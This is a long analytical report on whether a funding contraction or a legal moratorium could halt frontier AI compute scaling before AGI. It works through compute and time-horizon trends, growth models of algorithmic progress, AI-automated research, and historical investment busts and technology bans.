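# Could a Funding Contraction or a Regulatory Moratorium Halt Frontier AI Scaling Before AGI?

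## What frontier AI scaling is and what would count as halting it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies have improved their models largely by scaling, which means putting more computing power, data and money into each generation than into the last. The computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, updated in November 2026.

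Growth at that rate takes a great deal of money, hardware and electricity, and governments have to allow it. In a funding contraction, investors, lenders and parent companies would put less money into AI. A moratorium would be a legally binding stop on training advanced models or on building data centers. Whether either could end the growth before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives depends partly on the facts and partly on what "end" and "AGI" mean. People who disagree about the answer often define both terms differently.

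### How a frontier model comes about

The process starts with specialized chips that carry out the multiplications and additions inside a neural network. They cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and demand still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Companies install them in data centers by the hundred thousand. Analysts compare sites that use different chips by counting H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100, the leading chip of 2023. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028.

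The biggest data centers now draw close to a gigawatt, roughly what a million American homes use, and a site of that size takes about two years to build. This delay between deciding to fund capacity and being able to use it is called the lead time. Much of the money comes from the hyperscalers (Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta), which record it as capital expenditure (capex), or spending on long-lived assets.

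A training run in a data center uses chips and data to produce a model. In the first stage, pretraining, thousands of chips work in parallel for weeks or months to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing. The training software adjusts the model's internal numbers after each batch of predictions. The next stage, post-training, includes reinforcement learning, in which the software rewards correct answers. Post-training produces the "reasoning" models that write out long intermediate working before they answer.

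Researchers also run many smaller experiments to find out which methods are worth a full-sized run. AI agents now do some of this work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the agents' unaided success rate in October was 79% for monitoring training runs and 35% for launching them.

A company earns revenue by serving its finished model to users. The same chips can run experiments, train models or serve users, so a company that is short of chips has to choose among these uses. It could shrink its total computing budget and still enlarge its biggest training run, or it could keep buying chips and use them all to serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

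### The units of measurement

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Training compute for the leading language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020.

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same ability with less compute. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that it makes compute about three times as effective each year. Their clearest example is image recognition, where the compute needed to match AlexNet, the landmark system of 2012, has fallen by about two-thirds each year. Newer estimates for language models reach sixfold a year.

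Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. Genewein and colleagues estimate that it grows about tenfold a year. They multiply annual growth factors of 1.5 for hardware per dollar, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms, which gives 11.25, and round down. Replacing the first two factors with Epoch AI's figure of fivefold annual growth in training compute would give about fifteen. In both calculations, a factor of about three comes from better algorithms and doesn't require larger training runs, although researchers dispute how much of that gain would remain if they had less compute for experiments.

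All of these are inputs. The two most widely used measures of output are an index and a length of time.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, giving more weight to the more informative tests. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scores 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. Because the zero point is arbitrary, only differences between scores are meaningful, and the main signal is a change in how fast scores rise over time. The index also has the faults of its benchmarks, since developers can tune a model to do well on them.

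A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, compiles the standard series of these measurements, mostly from software tasks. In March 2025 the best public models had a time horizon of about an hour. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months. Over 2019–2025 the horizon had doubled more slowly, about every seven months (METR, January 2026).

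METR's estimate of how fast time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January set and estimated the human times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the series in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, including the uncertainty in human times, and found that a systematic error in those times could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant of the calculation. However, equal proportional increases in the horizon are not always equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

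A bigger complaint is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than METR's chart implies and are growing more slowly than forecasters expected. OpenAI's own figures support the first claim. In October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so the task length at which they succeed half the time is a few hours, roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours.

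The growth in these figures is less discouraging than Naam suggests. In March the agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long. So the length of real-work tasks they could complete at a fixed success rate more than doubled in seven months. Naam's comparison uses an 80% success rate, at which the growth from June to October looked much weaker.

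### The baseline in late 2026

Any halt must appear as a departure from current trends. The time-horizon row below comes from METR, and the other rows come from Epoch AI.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 1.7 years |
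| Cost of training | 3.5× | about 7 months |
| Highest ECI score, since September 2024 | +14 points | (linear) |
| Time horizon of the best public models | about 10× | 3.6 months |

The cost row shows why funding matters to scaling. Chip performance per dollar improves by about half each year, while the compute used in training runs grows fivefold, so spending has to rise to make up the difference. A cost that multiplies by 3.5 each year is about 43 times larger after three years.

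The growth rates in the first two rows cannot both continue forever. If the largest training runs grow fivefold each year while the computing power of new chips grows 2.5-fold, those runs take up twice as large a share of new capacity every year, unless companies spread each run over more months. Both the share and the length of a run have limits, so growth in training compute will at some point fall toward the growth in chip supply, even if nobody cuts funding and no government intervenes. Epoch AI nonetheless judges that the trends look set to continue through 2030. If growth in training compute does slow, the cause will not necessarily be a bust or a law.

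### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

When people talk about AI "stopping", they may mean a fall in the share prices of AI companies, a slowdown (compute still grows, but more slowly), a halt (frontier training compute stops growing), or a plateau (a lasting period with little gain in ability). Each of these can happen without the next one following.

Share prices fell steeply in late November 2026, as Zvi Mowshowitz recorded in *AI #196*, an issue of his weekly newsletter on AI. The same issue covers new model releases from OpenAI and Google, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician at Anthropic found with the company's model Claude. A few weeks are too short to show whether spending will follow prices down, but there are good reasons it could hold up, at least for a while. A lower share price makes it harder for a company to raise new money but doesn't reduce the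 cash it already has. Data centers that companies began building two years ago still open on schedule. And if some buyers drop out while others are waiting for chips, the first effect is a shorter queue.

Scaling has already slowed without halting. In 2023 the computing power of newly sold chips was growing about sixfold a year, and since 2024 it has grown 2.5-fold a year. Few people outside the industry noticed, because 2.5-fold growth still multiplies capacity by more than fifteen in three years. AI capabilities also improved faster in the same period. According to Epoch AI, the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Another Epoch AI analysis found the speed-up concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check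 answers automatically, so it may not extend to other areas.

The evidence for a halt without a plateau is more indirect, since frontier training compute has not stopped growing in recent years. The best evidence comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed an 11-week investigation, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) summarizes METR's finding that the company's models have improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and attributed most of it to AI's own help with research. The rate at which models improve can therefore change a lot without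 a matching change in the growth rate of compute. But compute was still growing throughout this period, so the finding does not show how much Anthropic's models would have improved without additional compute.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has released similar evidence in the company's figures for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts unfamiliar text after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz interprets them as showing that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that nearly all the progress came from post-training and reasoning. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is partly an artifact of measurement. Post-training and reasoning also use compute, often a lot of it, so one kind of scaling stalled while others continued.

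Conversely, companies might keep enlarging their training runs and gain little from it. Genewein and colleagues leave open the possibility that current methods will reach their natural limits by the end of the decade. Progress would then plateau even though scaling had not halted. Neither investors nor legislators would have caused the plateau, though investors might well respond to it.

Pacing, unlike a halt, means deliberately slowing gains in ability so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in 2026 for a voluntary global slowdown, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call. Pachocki proposed perplexity as a measure for such efforts. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, thought it a better measure than compute alone, because so much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.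 A legal moratorium that capped training compute would halt scaling by definition, but such efficiency gains could keep effective compute growing under the cap.

### Which AGI the halt must precede

According to Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, the term AGI came into use around 2007, when Ben Goertzel contrasted it with "narrow" AI that can only do one kind of thing, such as play chess. In the same year, Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, defined it more exactly as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their definition sets no threshold, and today's definitions differ mainly in where they put one.

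Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, uses a demanding definition of AGI, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The Free Press Journal reported in *"It's Soon"* (2026) that he has proposed a test for it, which is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity. In this report, "AGI" has this full-range sense unless qualified.

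Legg now distinguishes "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, from "full AGI", which can do everything human minds can, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

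The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, tracks a narrower milestone called the Automated Coder, an AI that could take over all the programming work of a company trying to build AGI, even if it could not do most people's jobs. Because AI research depends on programming, an Automated Coder could speed up later AI development.

AGI has not yet been reached by the stricter standards. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that lead its index, on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

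### The conditions a halt must meet

To count here, a halt must come before AGI, so whether an event qualifies can depend on which of the definitions above is used. If funding collapsed a year after minimal AGI arrived, that would be too late under Legg's lower threshold, but it might still be years before AGI as Hassabis defines it. The three-to-six-year gap that Legg expects is long enough for funding to collapse and recover. Any claim that scaling will or won't stop "before AGI" is therefore incomplete without a specified threshold.

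To halt scaling, a funding contraction would have to make training spending fall every year. Chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year, so a company that spent the same amount on training every year would still get about 50% more compute each year. To hold its training compute level, it would have to cut spending by about a third every year. The real path would be bumpier, since chip performance per dollar jumps when new generations arrive. The cuts would also have to reach the leading company. If one company fails and a rival's largest training run keeps growing, the rival takes the lead and scaling continues.

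A pause also has to last to count as a halt. A one-year freeze would leave training compute at a fifth of where the trend would have put it. But if chips kept arriving during that year, their owners could use them all in one very large run as soon as the freeze ended, and be back near the old trend within months. This stock of unused capacity is called a compute overhang.

Methods would also keep improving. If they became three times as efficient each year, effective compute would still grow ninefold over two years with no growth in training compute, and AGI could arrive during the halt.

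How long an interruption must last to count as a halt will depend on its cause. A funding contraction would have a delayed effect, because data centers already under construction would keep opening for up to two years. If funding recovered sooner, the contraction might cause only a small, temporary reduction in capacity later. A longer contraction would leave less hardware available when it ended. A moratorium on training could take effect on its first day, but unless it also covered chips and data centers, the computing capacity available for resuming training would keep growing while it lasted.

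## Growth models: how much a cut in computing power slows AI progress

If methods kept improving at their present rate, effective compute would triple every year even without larger training runs. But researchers find better methods largely by running experiments, which need the same chips as training runs. A shortage of compute could therefore slow progress both by making companies train smaller models than planned and by delaying the discovery of better methods.

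*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) combines both effects in one model. Its main result is that time horizons grow in proportion to compute, so halving the growth rate of compute eventually halves the growth rate of time horizons. If this result is right, a funding contraction or a moratorium would slow AI much more than the yearly tripling suggests. Progress since the paper was written has been faster than the strict version of the result allows, and people now disagree about how much of the extra speed comes from AI systems doing AI research.

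### From compute to time horizons

The model has two equations. One relates the time horizon to effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the multiplier that better algorithms supply. F can be any smooth function. The other equation describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute that goes into experiments. The exponent λ measures how much it helps to run more experiments, and β measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Economists use the same equation for the growth of ideas in a whole economy.

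Dividing by A gives the growth rate of A, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate stays constant only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, which happens when A grows λ/β times as fast as E. If algorithms improve faster than this, new ideas get harder to find and progress slows until it returns to that pace. Whitfill and colleagues expect this adjustment to have a half-life of months, as long as compute is growing quickly.

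The growth rate of the horizon follows from the first equation:

growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + growth of A)

Here ε is the percentage by which 1% more training compute lengthens the horizon when methods stay the same. If training compute and experimental compute grow at the same rate, then A grows at λ/β times that rate, and the formula becomes:

growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

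These growth rates are logarithmic, so fivefold growth a year counts as ln 5, or 1.61, and twofold growth as ln 2, or 0.69. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates, so the factor connecting them must have been steady too. Whitfill and colleagues assume it will stay steady.

They estimate ε at about 0.45, so a training run ten times larger, with no new methods, would lengthen the horizon 2.8-fold. For OpenAI, they take λ/β to be about 0.95. With those values, doubling the horizon every seven months requires compute to grow about 3.8-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post that summarizes their work, puts the actual growth at three- to fourfold, so the estimates are fairly consistent.

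The model's most contestable assumption is that experimental compute is the only input to better algorithms, so hiring more researchers has no effect. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues relax this assumption by adding human labor, which at OpenAI has grown about 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. Labor that grew much faster than a human workforce would reduce the slowdown further.

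### The test on open models

If the model is right, horizons should rise as a power of training compute when methods stay fixed, forming a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Whitfill and colleagues looked for that line in two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each developer trained the different sizes of model in its family with nearly the same methods. The researchers ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the other horizons from scores on other benchmarks.

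A single slope fitted to all 30 data points explained about 91% of the variation left after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks (R² = 0.906). The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained all its Llama sizes on the same body of text, so the largest had too little data for their size and used their compute inefficiently. Adjusting for this with a standard formula raised the R² to 0.949.

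That is a good fit over about four orders of magnitude of compute, and it suggests that ε is roughly constant. But the test deliberately held algorithms fixed, so it can't show whether algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute, which is the other half of the model. Both families also predate the reasoning models that have driven much of the progress since. Whitfill and colleagues don't regard the test as decisive.

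The flattening might also be real. Letting the line bend improved the fit to 0.972, and each further multiplication of compute then produced a smaller gain. If so, a slowdown in compute would slow AI progress more.

### OpenAI's spending plan

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's own forecast of its computing costs up to 2030, converting dollars into operations by assuming that chips would keep getting cheaper at the 2018–2025 rate. Under that forecast, compute follows its historical trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. Models would reach a one-month time horizon in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the trend implies. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

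Harder milestones are delayed longer because the slowdown affects only progress after 2028, and more of the progress they require comes after then. If the trend line bends, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven.

The dates are already outdated, and faster progress now leaves fewer milestones for a later shortage to delay. A work-month is about 167 hours. At the current doubling time, public models would go from a 27-hour horizon to a 167-hour one in less than ten months, reaching the one-month mark in the second half of 2027. The slowdown in OpenAI's plan starts after that, so it would no longer delay this milestone.

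### A cut from fivefold to twofold growth

Suppose growth in compute had fallen from fivefold to twofold a year in November 2026 because developers lacked money, chips or permission. If the exponential growth rate of horizons were strictly proportional to that of compute, it would fall to 43% of its former value (ln 2 / ln 5 ≈ 0.43). A doubling time of 3.6 months would then lengthen to about 8.4 months.

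Going from 27 hours to 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work, takes 6.2 doublings. That's about 22 months at the current pace and 52 months after the cut. The table gives the same calculation for other growth rates.

| Growth in compute per year | Horizon doubling time | Time from 27 to 2,000 hours | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× (the trend) | 3.6 months | 22 months | September 2028 |
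| 2.5× (current growth in chip supply) | 6.3 months | 39 months | February 2030 |
| 2× | 8.4 months | 52 months | March 2031 |
| 1.49× (constant spending, cheaper chips) | 14.5 months | 90 months | May 2034 |
| 1× (a halt) | no steady growth | | |

Real progress would slow less abruptly, partly because companies can move compute from experiments to training. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Epoch AI expects longer construction times to slow the growth of companies' total compute, but says the largest training runs could still grow fivefold a year for another one to two years by taking a larger share of it.

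Whitfill and colleagues estimate that training uses about a tenth of all research compute. If the total doubled each year while training compute grew fivefold, training's share would rise to 25% after one year and 63% after two. In the third year, training would need more compute than the company had. The slowdown in horizon growth would be about a third in the first year, instead of 57%, and about half in the second, when experiments would get no additional compute.

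In the last row of the table, growth fades gradually. With experimental compute frozen, algorithms keep improving, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. If we set β to 1 for illustration and start from the usual threefold annual improvement, algorithms would get 2.1 times better in the first year of a freeze and 3.2 times better over two years, compared with nine times better over two years of steady progress. If training compute were frozen as well, the 3.2-fold gain would lengthen time horizons by only about 70%.

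### The acceleration since 2025

Time horizons doubled every seven months in 2019–2025. Kinniment and colleagues now measure a doubling time of 3.6 months, so the growth rate has risen about 1.9-fold. If horizons were strictly proportional to compute, the growth rate of compute would have had to rise by the same factor. These rates are logarithmic, so a 1.9-fold rise would take compute growth from 3.5-fold a year to about 11-fold, or from fivefold to about 23-fold.

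Growth in computing power did not speed up. Epoch AI's data show that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown at a steady rate of fivefold a year since 2020, and the supply of new chips has grown more slowly since 2024 than it did before. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's total spending on compute rose a little over fourfold a year between 2023 and the third quarter of 2026. With cheaper chips, that would mean its computing power grew about sixfold a year, but much of that is used to serve customers.

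An individual model can still be larger than the trend predicts. Anthropic's Mythos, released in the spring of 2026, looked like a jump. Todd warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an unusually large and unsustainable increase in training compute might explain it, but METR's later investigation at Anthropic suggested otherwise.

So the factor connecting compute to time horizons has changed, most likely because methods changed. Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, an overview of its forecasting work, summarizes an April 2026 report in which Jean-Stanislas Denain and Alexander Barry found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of ability and attributed it to reasoning models. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that two years of doubling every 3.5 months would leave horizons about ten times longer than the old trend would. It explains that companies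 achieved this faster doubling without raising compute faster than before, because reinforcement learning at first used a small fraction of training compute. It also forecast that progress would slow in 2026–27, but by November 2026 it had not.

Compute still matters after a one-off gain of this kind. If reasoning models only made progress faster, a compute cut would slow the new rate by the same proportion as the old one, as the worked example assumes. If some of the new growth needs no additional compute, the cut slows progress less. For example, if half of today's growth in time horizons would continue regardless of the cut, reducing compute growth from fivefold to twofold would lengthen the doubling time to 5.0 months instead of 8.4, and reaching a 2,000-hour horizon would take 31 months instead of 52.

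### When AI does the research

Whitfill and colleagues deliberately exclude a software-only feedback loop. In such a loop, AI systems discover better algorithms, which let the same chips run more AI researchers, who then improve the algorithms further. If the loop were strong enough, progress would accelerate on a fixed stock of chips, even if data center construction stopped or funding collapsed, as long as existing data centers kept running.

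The paper's labor appendix lets us calculate how strong the loop must be for progress to accelerate. It models research effort as a mix of experimental compute and labor, E^(1−α) × L^α, and estimates α at about 0.67 for OpenAI. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling A doubles the amount of AI labor a given chip can supply. On a fixed stock of compute, progress then accelerates only if α × λ/β exceeds 1. The OpenAI estimates give 0.64, so the loop would fade, but algorithms would still improve about fivefold in the two-year freeze described above, instead of 3.2-fold.

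The loop matters more while compute is still growing, because new chips add AI researchers as well as experiments. On the same estimates, A would eventually grow 2.6 times as fast as compute, up from 0.95 times, and time horizons would grow nearly twice as fast for any given growth in compute. The acceleration since 2025 has been about that large, but the match is probably partly luck, because AI has not taken over all research. The growth rate of time horizons would still be proportional to that of compute, so a cut from fivefold to twofold compute growth would eventually remove the same 57% of a faster rate of progress.

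All of this depends on λ/β, whose value nobody knows well. If it were 1.5 instead of 0.95, the loop would be self-sustaining. The 0.95 figure comes from a November 2025 article by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who argued that the whole debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realize, and called for experiments.

How labor and compute combine is just as uncertain. In the formula with α, enough labor can make up for any shortage of compute. Economists often use a more general formula with a parameter ρ, where values below zero mean that each input is of limited use without the other. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Tom Davidson's analysis for the research organization Forethought, takes ρ = −0.2 as an example. At that value, unlimited superintelligent labor would speed up software progress by at most a factor of about 30. If the two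 inputs have equal weights, the limit is exactly 32, and it falls to 4 at ρ = −0.5 and 2 at ρ = −1.

A ceiling of 30 would let AI make years of progress in months before compute became the limit, while a ceiling of 2 would allow little more than Anthropic may already have achieved. Either ceiling is proportional to the compute available, so losing half the chips would halve it. Experts convened by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) to discuss automated AI research disagreed about how fast and how important it would be, according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*.

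### What AI labor replaces at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents have become more reliable at research tasks since March 2026. Their daily working time per researcher also rose elevenfold, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour workdays, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site ixbt.com. More than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once by mid-October.

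If compute growth fell from fivefold to twofold a year, effective research labor would have to grow about elevenfold a year, up from 1.6-fold, to fully offset the fall, according to the formula with labor. Agents' hours have grown by that much, but their effective labor has not, because an hour of agent work is often worth less than an hour of a researcher's. OpenAI's earlier report, from September 2026, found that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Agents also run on chips, so a severe compute shortage would reduce the labor meant to replace compute.

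A survey of 101 people in OpenAI's research organization compares the value of compute, staff and coding agents more directly. The median respondent would give up 40% of the team's headcount or 30% of its compute for three months to keep their coding agents. In the formula that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt uses, progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Losing 30% of compute would then slow research by 15%, and losing 40% of the staff would slow it by 24%, which implies that the agents speed up research by roughly 1.2 to 1.3 times. After one year of twofold instead of fivefold growth, a company would have 60% less compute than on the trend, twice the cut that the median respondent would accept to keep the agents. However, the question was hypothetical, and the agents are improving quickly.

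Agents are also better at carrying out research than at directing it. Post-training and safety researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, while some pretraining researchers had developed ideas together with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports success rates for the agents of 69% on communication, 58% on analysis and 43% on building research infrastructure. Part of the improvement since March may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegated.

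OpenAI runs more experiments per researcher than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, but it notes that its compute has grown a lot over the same period. It says compute is a limiting factor that may matter more as other bottlenecks disappear. If agents make experiments easier to think up and code, researchers will have more experiments waiting for chips.

OpenAI's results have so far improved less than one would expect from the activity figures. On the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI reports for the industry since late 2024. Even that small difference is doubtful, because OpenAI's models score higher on the company's version than on the original.

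### How much of Anthropic's speed comes from AI

The evidence from Anthropic is stronger and harder to check. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the company's 1.9-fold acceleration to AI. But Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the acceleration estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

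Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought even the central figure could be too high, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress in 2023–2025, the basis for comparison, may have been unusually slow. METR also thought the figure could be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

Anthropic's employees said in informal polls that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, instead used the amount of code Anthropic's contributors merge each day, which is eight times what it was in 2021–2024. Assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old, he concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output, though some of his colleagues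 disagree.

In Greenblatt's formula, doubling labor without adding compute makes progress 1.5 times as fast, and making it 1.9 times as fast would take about 3.2 times as much labor. Kwa's lower bound therefore leaves a gap, which larger gains in labor or more compute for experiments could fill.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but training is only a small part of research. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) reasons that if AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute for testing their ideas. When he counts that increase separately, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. He infers the increase from Anthropic's incentives, not from the company's accounts. If he is right, a cut in experimental compute would undo much of the acceleration that people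 now credit to AI. He concludes that regulations restricting research compute look more useful than they did.

METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the investigation and was not confident in the result. Anthropic then redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. The finding also concerns a company whose compute is growing quickly, so it is weak evidence about what would happen after a cut.

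### Limits to working in parallel

Automated research could face limits even with plenty of chips. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two teams who make the same discovery achieve no more than one team would. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. Standard growth models, including Whitfill's, omit this constraint and let progress speed up without limit as research inputs grow.

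Phil Trammell, who heads economics research at Epoch AI, describes two obstacles. The first is that many computations have to wait for earlier ones, so a company with twice the chips can run twice as many experiments at once but can't finish any single experiment sooner. The second is that a million AI researchers have to avoid duplicating one another's work, learn from one another's results and agree on where to look next. AI systems have some advantages here, since new copies start with everything the old ones know. But they also tend to think alike, which Trammell considers a severe limitation, since many copies of one brilliant physicist may get less done than two physicists who think differently.

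The outcome in Trammell's model depends on how fast the tools for dividing and coordinating research improve. If they keep up with the growing number of AI researchers, the usual forecasts of an explosion stand. If they improve more slowly but still faster than AI technology as a whole, the explosion comes later. If they support only ordinary exponential growth, automation makes progress faster but doesn't make it accelerate forever. No one has measured which case applies. Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably produce an explosion of some kind. He proposes giving the same research problem to teams with different numbers of AI agents to see when extra agents stop helping.

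His argument weakens the claim that AI labor can make up for a cut in compute, because the additional labor may be hard to use. But in his model, the pace of research depends on whichever is scarcer, research inputs or the means of coordinating them, so a company with more AI researchers than it can coordinate could lose some of its compute and hardly slow down.

### Innovations that a compute cap would have allowed

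Growth models treat algorithmic progress as one smooth quantity. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute instead looked at individual discoveries. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used by the developers of two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he used the original paper to estimate the total operations in its experiments and the capacity of the hardware.

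Many of the innovations needed little computing power. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was developed in experiments on a single machine with eight chips. A quarter of the innovations used a negligible number of operations, because they were faster ways of doing mathematically identical calculations and needed no full training run to check. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, was tested on hardware with nearly 600 times the capacity of the transformer's machine.

 

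Barnett then asked whether researchers could have developed the 36 innovations under various caps on compute. If a regulator had limited total operations to the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model, about half would still have been possible. A limit of eight H100 chips would also have allowed about half, and the largest data center today has the equivalent of 1.5 million. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

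If all innovations were equally valuable, losing half of them would still cut the yearly improvement in methods from threefold to about 1.7-fold. But their value varies, and a count can't show whether the cap would have blocked the important ones. The count also leaves out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, the leading companies' secret methods, and all of post-training, where much of the recent progress has come from. Researchers under a cap would also adapt by running smaller experiments and stopping unpromising ones sooner, so some of the blocked innovations might have appeared anyway.

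A fixed cap would also become more restrictive over time. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the operations used grew about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett calculates that if this continues, the median such innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 operations, and the median hardware will be about 1,000 H100s. Caps at those levels might then slow algorithmic progress, though they would still be 10 to 100 times below what companies used for frontier training in 2025. His data can't show whether researchers needed the extra compute, as Whitfill's model requires, or used it because they had it.

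A narrower restriction could leave more compute for experiments. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the training workloads it tracked fell by 59% in a week. Its researchers used the freed chips for other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. A moratorium that covered only the largest training runs would also let companies reassign chips, and in Whitfill's model every chip they moved to experiments would speed up algorithmic progress.

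## Historical cases: investment busts and technology bans

The growth models estimate how much a given cut in computing power would slow AI, but not how deep a cut is likely to be or how long it would last. The histories of other technologies that lost funding or faced bans offer some evidence on both points.

Money ran short in the two AI winters, the railway bust and the telecom bust. Scientists or governments held back recombinant DNA and human cloning. American nuclear power faced both funding shortages and restrictions.

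| Case | Trigger | Depth of the fall | Duration | Progress meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First AI winter | Unmet promises, a critical British report, US defense cuts | Large cuts in Britain and the US | 1974–1980 | Slow, but expert systems emerged |
| Second AI winter | Cheaper ordinary computers, disappointing expert systems | Market for specialized AI computers collapsed | 1987–1993 | Yes, notably in neural networks |
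| British railways | Profits far below expectations | Investment down 77% in four years | Over a decade | Network and traffic kept growing |
| Telecoms | Overestimated internet traffic | US capital spending roughly halved | About a decade | Yes |
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists' own safety worries | Some kinds of experiment stopped | 7 months, then strict rules | Yes |
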